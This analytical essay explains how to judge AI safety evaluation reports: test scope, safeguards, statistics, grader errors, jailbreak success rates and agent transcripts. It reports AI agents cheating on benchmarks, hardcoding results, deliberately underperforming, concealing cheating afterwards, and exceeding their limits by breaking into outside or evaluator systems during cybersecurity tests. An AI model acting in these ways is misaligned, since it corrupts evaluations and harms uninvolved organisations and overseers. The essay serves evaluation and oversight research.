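Small differences in scope can change a score, so different figures for the same test can all be right. OpenAI gave Astra a virology troubleshooting test designed by SecureBio, and Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, left out the questions the model refused, and reported 57.8%.

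Settings within a product matter too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company ran its tests of disallowed content and mental health at the models' lowest reasoning setting, because most usage happens there. That is a sensible way to describe the typical user's experience, but a claim about people who choose longer reasoning would need another test.

Even a careful system card can be unclear about scope. Anthropic states in its summary of findings on catastrophic risks that "all the evaluations in this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, in the detailed account of the biology tests, it explains that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. Someone who read only the summary could easily attribute those scores to the wrong checkpoint.

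### Testing before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report tests of a model from both before and after its safeguards are turned on. The earlier tests show what a person could get from the model by defeating the safeguards, and the later tests show how well the safeguards hold.

A model that gives no useful answers about weapons may lack the information, or it may have it and refuse. The difference matters once somebody finds a new jailbreak or steals the weights, because only the second kind of model then becomes dangerous. Conversely, a high score measured without safeguards does not show that an ordinary user could get the same help with safeguards in place.

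When FAR.AI compared company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 from both before and after safeguards were applied. Anthropic had published only pre-safeguard results for Claude 3.5, and Google had published only post-safeguard results for Gemini 1.5.

On one of Astra's biology tests, whether the model reaches OpenAI's warning level depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI sets the warning level at 80%, the consensus score of experts. Astra scored 63.33%, which is below that level, but 90% with refusals counted as correct. If it never refused, it would probably score somewhere in between, since it would get some of the questions it had refused wrong.

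Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, warns that readers who see only the result with safeguards applied may credit the model with safety that comes from the surrounding system. A customer who runs the same model without those safeguards would not get that protection.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies concluded that their models lacked certain dangerous abilities, but the models often did well on the tests for those abilities. His main complaint was that the companies didn't explain why such strong results still implied that the models were safe.

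OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain why o3 wasn't already giving such help or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones decided the outcome.

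Stein-Perlman also suspected weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The independent evaluator METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind's score on one AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

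None of this shows that the models were dangerous. The companies may have had good reasons that they left out, and Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked some of his examples of poor elicitation. But without the companies' reasons, readers could not check whether the conclusion followed from the scores.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Two months later, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard that covers much of the missing explanation. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, human or other baselines, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing for missing it.

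To get full credit on one criterion, a developer must state which score ranges would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those ranges before running the test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party and publish that party's statement instead.

Like CONSORT, STREAM covers only the reporting, so a high score doesn't mean that the test was good or that the model is safe.

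In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators applied it to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions.

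The researchers also showed how much a missing detail could matter. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later used a harder format, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

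Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and the companies behind them were already among the most open. The scoring also involved judgement, although the researchers discussed their disagreements and invited the companies to object.

### System cards in September 2026

The gap has narrowed since then. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's harder format and compares Astra with experts on all four of its tests of practical lab knowledge. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of them when refusals were counted as correct, so OpenAI treats it as able to give novices meaningful help. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Both companies therefore base their case for release on safeguards in this area, and no longer have to explain why an expert-level score is harmless.

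Stein-Perlman's question still applies to the next level up, where a model could help create new biological weapons. OpenAI concludes that Astra does not reach this level because it stayed below the warning level on all four relevant tests. OpenAI set three of those warning levels partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that choosing the levels was difficult. It does not say on how many of the four tests a model would have to reach the warning level to change the conclusion. It describes elicitation only in general terms, and it describes the types of question in its hands-on knowledge test but does not print any of them.

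Anthropic's equivalent judgement depends more on expert opinion. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. These reasons are sensible, but an outsider can't tell how much better the model's ideas would have to be before Anthropic changed its conclusion.

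The outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but finds the evidence for it limited. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and one of them gave it zero out of four. The reviewers also suspect Anthropic gave the model too little compute on a test of RNA design, and they object that no third party checked the judgement.

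The problem extends beyond these two cards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

### Turning "low risk" into four claims

Risk labels are hard to check on their own. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. A reader who knew only the label could not have spotted the error.

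xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contains a typical statement of this kind. xAI believes that, with its mitigations, the model "presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". The mitigations include safety training and a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The table restates this as four claims, with invented tests and numbers where xAI's sentence has none.

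| Claim | Type | Artifact needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Without its refusals, the model scores below novices on a test of weapons-related laboratory work | Bound | The weights or access to a version without refusals, with the prompts and grading rules |
| With the safeguards on, skilled attackers cannot get usable weapons instructions in 40 hours | Adequacy of a safeguard | Transcripts of the attacks, the system prompt, and access to the product for new attempts |
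| In 1,000 agent tasks, the model exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1% of runs | Rate | Transcripts of every run, with the grading rules |
| The version xAI released meets a standard for acceptable risk that it set before testing | Fitness for release | The dated standard, and a scope statement linking the tested checkpoint to the released one |

The second claim needs the most care. xAI reports that its mitigations "curtail a majority of the risk", which could leave almost half of it. If customers can replace the system prompt with their own, their safeguards may also differ from the ones xAI tested.

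xAI adds that Grok 4 Fast's dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both harmless and dangerous uses, are below those of the larger Grok 4. This comparison supports the first claim only if Grok 4 itself is below the novice level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a similar argument: Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated a very low alignment risk. In September, after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low". If the same uncertainty applies to Fable 5, the rating for Opus 5 needs another look too, even if nothing about Opus 5 has changed.

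## What aggregate scores can support

A single published score may not settle one of those four claims, that the model exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1% of agent tasks. A developer that saw nine failures in 1,000 tasks can truthfully report 0.9%. But a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have nine or fewer failures in nearly half of such tests, so the score is weak evidence that the model would stay below 1% on further tasks of the same kind. Four failures would be much better evidence, because a model with a 1% failure rate would have four or fewer in only about 3% of tests.

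### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with an observed one. For a rate p measured over n independent runs, the usual 95% interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The invented refusal score of 94% on 500 prompts has an interval from 91.9% to 96.1%, which is entirely above the developer's 90% threshold. With 100 prompts, the interval would run from 89.3% to 98.7%. Because that range includes 90%, the same score wouldn't establish that the threshold was met. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't calculate an interval.

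The way refusals are scored can change a result more than sampling error does. Astra scored 63.33% on OpenAI's 60-question biology test, with an interval from about 51% to 76% if the model took the test once. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90%.

The formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because an observed failure rate of zero gives an interval with no width. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 300 runs leaves an upper limit of about 1%. (Navaie's formula gives 1.3% because it is for a two-sided interval.) Astra's 0% on the test of unauthorised targets would leave an upper limit of 3% if OpenAI had done 100 runs, or 0.3% if it had done 1,000. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, a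 developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the testing company Gray Swan, includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. A model that cheats once in a scenario will probably cheat there again, so a reader learns less about new scenarios from five repeats than from five different scenarios.

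Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. If Neon's score is about as uncertain, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4.7 points, which is larger than the 3.9-point gap. These scores are therefore not a sound basis for choosing between the two models. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, a difference from the other two that sampling error can't plausibly explain.

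### Correcting for grader errors

An interval covers chance but leaves out mistakes by the grader. Suppose a grader looks for harmful answers. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it correctly lets through. The observed rate combines real catches with false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

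Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use an equivalent equation to show how graders distort safety results. Rearranging it gives a correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented refusal test, the apology-counting grader caught 30 of the 55 harmful answers and raised no false alarms, so its sensitivity was 55% and its specificity 100%. Dividing the observed 6% rate of harmful answers by 0.55 gives 11%, which matches the more careful grader's rate.

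When failures are rare, specificity matters enormously. The table takes an observed rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 60%.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 1.7% |
| 98% | 0% |

If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, false alarms alone can account for the whole score. If it wrongly flags 3% (a specificity of 97%), the formula gives a negative rate, which means the specificity estimate is too low or chance has affected one of the figures.

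Developers can estimate both error rates by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions. By the rule of three, the grader would have to judge about 300 harmless answers without a false alarm to show that its specificity is at least 99%. The correction also magnifies sampling error. In the 99% row, dividing by 0.59 makes the confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide. A score published without the grader's error rates may be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which.

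### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan's tests of misuse safeguards measure the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. As with retries of the refusal test, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance for each attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, 1.4% becomes about 76% and 2.9% becomes about 95%.

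If the average success rate is 1.4%, someone who simply sends the same request 100 times has at most a 76% chance of getting through. The chance is that high only if every request is equally likely to succeed. If 1.4% of requests work every time and the rest never do, resending adds nothing and the chance stays at 1.4%. The average is the same in both cases. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could do better than 76%, since later attempts would be more likely to succeed than the first.

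Success was uneven in Gray Swan's Arena, where members of the public compete to break models. Testers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 testers had any success, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The average tester sent over 1,200 messages, and if each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have broken a model at least once. Some of the unsuccessful testers probably gave up after a few messages, which would explain part of the pattern. Differences in skill and target difficulty probably explain much of the rest. A per-attempt average is therefore a poor guide to what the best attackers can do, and those are the attackers a weapons safeguard most needs to stop.

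### Why attack success rates from different studies often can't be compared

Chouldechova's team at Microsoft argues that many papers compare attack success rates that measure different things. The team's main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who tested two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for the other, GCG.

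Huang's team generated one response per prompt for GCG. For their own method they generated 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the comparison is like comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Huang's method may still be better, but those two numbers can't establish that.

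Chouldechova's team then reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts, taking 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The single-response average alone would not have revealed this change.

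In another experiment, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on the same model. The two teams used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of a sophisticated jailbreak's apparent power can come from trying many times.

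Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. A best-of-392 rate and a single-try rate fail the first condition. Many of Chu's "harmful" requests fail the second. For example, one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is hardly dangerous.

Using the same test and the same grader for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In the paper's example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%. For the first system, the grader correctly flags 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. For the second, the figures are 76% and 16%. The paper also cites a real case. Andriushchenko and colleagues found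 that their graders often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

Researchers can seldom repair such comparisons later unless somebody logged the individual attempts. The models in these experiments are old, and the percentages would differ for current ones, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model. Current scoreboards still use incompatible units. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to break them reliably. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A reader can't convert those results into Gray Swan's percentages without knowing what an attempt costs and how quickly attackers improve.

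### What Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis release

Gray Swan publishes its charts and the data behind them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. According to Faisal, the data include results for each model and test environment. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders can compare models and look for weak spots, but they can't judge whether the test items are good. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so readers have reason to want independent verification.

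Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines four public tests with an adversarial test that the company developed, and it covers only harms that nearly everybody condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is more a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Outsiders can rerun the public tests, but not always in full. For example, Scale AI wrote over 1,010 prompts for FORTRESS, which underlies one of the four tests, and put 500 of them in the public dataset.

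A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so the index also counts how often models answer harmless ones, though it gives more weight to refusing harmful ones. If refusals counted twice as much, to use an invented weighting, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 90%, the same as a model that scores 90% on both. A hospital and a bank might prefer different models. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, which is more useful to a buyer than the combined score.

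Comparisons between open and closed models need extra care. Artificial Analysis runs proprietary models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. This setup reasonably represents what a motivated attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. It is less informative about an open-weight model that a company offers to customers with a filter attached.

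### How far to trust the reporter

The evidence suggests that developers don't routinely make up the scores they report. The research organisation Epoch AI compared reported scores with its own reruns for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
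|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Each check is fairly weak on its own, because with a standard error of 2.7 points, a developer could add five points to its score without making the difference significant. The rows are more convincing together. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. In the other seven rows, the reported scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a margin of error of at least two points either way. Large, systematic inflation is therefore unlikely on this test, but slight inflation would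 be hard to detect.

Outsiders can also run GPQA Diamond themselves, so a company that inflated its score would risk getting caught, which is much less likely with a private weapons test. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* (2024) that the UK AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them. Even readers who trusted the institute completely could not use those scores to judge a particular product.

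Accurate benchmark scores can still mislead. In the 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan argues that specific claims about scores are "almost always correct" but the headlines based on them often aren't. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a general-knowledge test when allowed to reason step by step, but compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such reasoning. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

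Chan's example from biology is more serious. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a bioweapon. Experts did better with the model at all five stages, and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, used a stricter significance threshold to account for this, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task and that adding the results together gives a significant effect. The method of combining results determined whether the effect was significant, and Chan could object only because OpenAI had published the results for each stage.

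### Item-by-item results

Releasing a pass or fail for every test item takes a developer little effort, and it lets readers check things they can't check from an average. For example, the released data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page cover 81 models on 450 prompts, or 36,450 results. XSTest mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. A model that scores 90% made 45 mistakes, but a reader can't tell from the average alone whether it refused 45 harmless requests or answered 45 dangerous ones.

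Item-level results also allow much more precise comparisons between models. Suppose one model fails 30 of 500 prompts and another fails 45. From the totals alone, the difference is just short of statistical significance. If the second model fails the same 30 prompts as the first plus 15 more, then all 15 prompts on which the models differ favor the first. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. If the models have no failures in common, the split is 45 to 30, which could reasonably be due to chance.

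With many models and many items, researchers can also estimate how hard each item is. The simplest method, the Rasch model, sets the probability of a correct response at σ(θ − z), where θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted this to 80% of the XSTest results and tested it on the rest. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out response, it rated the correct one as more likely to be correct about 90% of the time. Because the results are this regular, a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones stands out. The cause might be a grading mistake, or the model might be underperforming on purpose.

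*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) applied related methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The paper warns that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and that their scores are highly correlated. Good results on eight benchmarks may therefore be much weaker evidence than good results on eight independent tests. The analysis also found that refusal strictness and truthfulness are separate factors, so a model can be strong on one and weak on the other, and a combined average would obscure the difference.

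### The claims a score can reach

A score is direct evidence for a claim about a rate if the reader trusts the reporter to have run the test as described and counted every run. It can support a comparison if the test and conditions were the same for both models and the grader makes similar errors on each. If the claim is that a failure rate stays below some limit, a test with no failures sets an upper bound on the rate under the tested conditions, and a score clearly above the limit refutes the claim. Unfavourable results are usually more credible, since a developer has little reason to invent them. Dangerous capabilities are a partial exception, because a developer can use an alarming score to advertise how powerful its model is.

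No single score can establish a cause, such as why Astra's biology scores rose, or show whether a model is fit for release. A per-attempt rate also can't show that a safeguard is adequate, because it doesn't measure how long attackers will keep trying or what they learn as they try.

A failure rate above zero is not enough to support the existence claim that at least one failure occurred, because graders make mistakes. The 2% in the grader example could consist entirely of false alarms. Graders can also be wrong about successes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of individual runs of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating.

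## What transcripts add

The auditors had to look at individual runs to find so much cheating in the cybersecurity benchmark, because a pass won by cheating adds as much to a score as an honest one. Outsiders with transcripts can tell the two apart, but how much they learn depends on what each transcript includes and who chose the transcripts.

### What a full transcript contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the model received before it acted, such as the task, its rules, the available tools and any system prompt. The benchmark, the scaffold and the company hosting the model may each supply some of these, so reconstructing exactly what the model saw can take some work. The execution is the model's reasoning and actions at each step, along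 with the results those actions returned, including error messages. The outputs are the final answer and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision.

A partial transcript that shows a model's actions and their results is enough to tell whether the model can exploit a software flaw. Deciding whether the model cheated also requires the rules of the task.

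Reasoning is the part of a transcript most often missing. Current models usually write out a chain of thought before they act, but developers often withhold it or show outsiders only a summary. This is a serious loss because monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and answers alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). For example, if a coding agent deletes a failing test, the action looks the same whether the agent thought the test was obsolete or wanted to hide the failure, and a summary may omit the reasoning that would show which.

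Even government testers don't always get the full reasoning. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how models reason about cheating, but had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning. AISI had a different problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes before each action and rarely wrote any before the actions that AISI classified as cheating.

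### Misleading passes and failures

Some models refuse a task, and others stop engaging with it without explanation. Kirgis and colleagues note that graders often count both as failures, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 30%, but it solved half the tasks it attempted. A reader of the transcripts could work that out even if the developer didn't report refusals separately.

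Faulty tests can also lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, using a measure that counts a task only if the agent solves it in all five attempts. They concluded that errors and ambiguities in some tasks caused the benchmark to understate what leading agents could do by nearly 50% on this measure.

AISI accidentally made one of its cybersecurity tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A table of scores would not distinguish this run from any other failure.

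AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task. Every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines that were not part of the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

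### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) released the transcripts of all 21,730 of their agent test runs. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000.

The models produced and consumed about 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of words), far too many for the researchers to read, so they used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for behaviour the user describes. Their main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from 36 pairings of model and scaffold. The tasks came from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research).

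In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, because agents can recover from them. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, even successful runs almost always included at least one failed tool call.

Agents on AssistantBench also received conflicting instructions. The benchmark prompt said to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold prompt said to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their accuracy. Diagnosing this problem requires the instructions as well as the scores and answers.

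Some results were too high. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the official answers online. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests. For the airline tasks, one scaffold in the benchmark's official repository contained actual test examples, so the team had to discard the results of runs it had already paid for.

The transcripts also helped separate harmless failures from harmful ones. For example, some agents booked a flight with the wrong credit card. A typical web benchmark gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details, so two agents with the same score could pose very different risks.

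Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent's results by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This let them measure its false alarms, but not how many cases it had missed. All the transcripts are public, so others can look for the missed cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI also warns that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

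The 96% makes good behaviour in that test weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. It doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Looking only at the other 4% of cases wouldn't solve the problem, because the model may have had the same suspicion without writing it down, and those cases may have differed in other ways too.

Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that developers would penalise it for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer wrongly on purpose. In another run, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. Anyone who saw only the answers would find nothing unusual about the second run. But reasoning that shows no problem is weak evidence that there is none, because the models in AISI's study often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

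### Searching millions of transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that Anthropic's evaluation partner had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these incidents and missed a fourth.

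Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

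This is much better evidence than the first search. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Claude would not have reviewed any incident that the first scan missed. Outsiders can't check for missed incidents without the transcripts, so they have to trust Anthropic's claim that it found nothing else.

AISI has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It uses a language model to look for cheating, and repeatedly improved that monitor to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on cases people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor probably still misses some cases.

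### Chosen examples and random samples

A transcript that a developer or critic picked can prove that a behaviour has occurred at least once, but it can't show how often the behaviour occurs. Three transcripts of sabotage might be the only three in a million runs, and a set of thirty polite refusals might come from a test in which the model usually helped.

Random samples of transcripts can be used to estimate how often a problem occurs, but the rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples. If five transcripts show no problem, the rule gives an upper limit of 60% on the problem's frequency, while the exact limit is 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n transcripts).

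| Random transcripts with no problem found | 95% upper limit on the problem's frequency | Chance of missing a problem that affects 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | Less than 0.001% |

These limits assume that the reader notices every problem. If a reader catches only 60% of them, 59 clean transcripts give an upper limit of about 8%.

Companies that sign up to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also include any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office asks. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies providing the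 most advanced models.

Five transcripts are enough to show what a test looks like and perhaps to reveal an absurd grading rule, but far too few to show that a problem is rare. The AI Office's right to ask for more is therefore the more valuable part of the provision. The public may never see any of the transcripts.

A sample also stops being random if the developer redraws it until the transcripts look good. To prevent this, an outsider could choose the run numbers from a complete list, but would still need some proof that the transcripts are genuine.

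A complete count avoids the sampling problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a cybersecurity challenge that AISI gave to Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 33%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. A reader who saw only those nine transcripts couldn't tell whether to expect such behaviour in one run in five or one in five thousand. The rate applies only to a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't estimate what ordinary customers will experience.

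### The criticism that scheming research relies on anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, criticises research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming should avoid these mistakes.

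The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee named Nim was learning to form sentences in sign language. After studying video recordings of Nim's sessions, Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim was largely responding to prompts and copying signs his teachers had just made. The recordings served the same purpose as transcripts because they showed what the teachers did, which a list of Nim's most impressive utterances would have left out.

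Kirgis and colleagues partly defend the use of individual cases, arguing that a small number of incidents may be all a safety investigation needs. A person can easily confirm that a coding agent deleted a database, for instance, so they think investigators should concentrate on not missing other cases. Two of the critics, Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, also co-wrote this paper. The two positions are compatible, because showing that a model schemed requires evidence of its motive, while showing that it deleted a database does not.

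Anthropic makes a different argument for its own case studies of misbehaviour, calling them "concrete anchor points" for threats that would otherwise remain abstract. Once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they can design tests to measure how often agents do so. This is a good reason to publish striking examples, but it implies that researchers still need to do the measuring.

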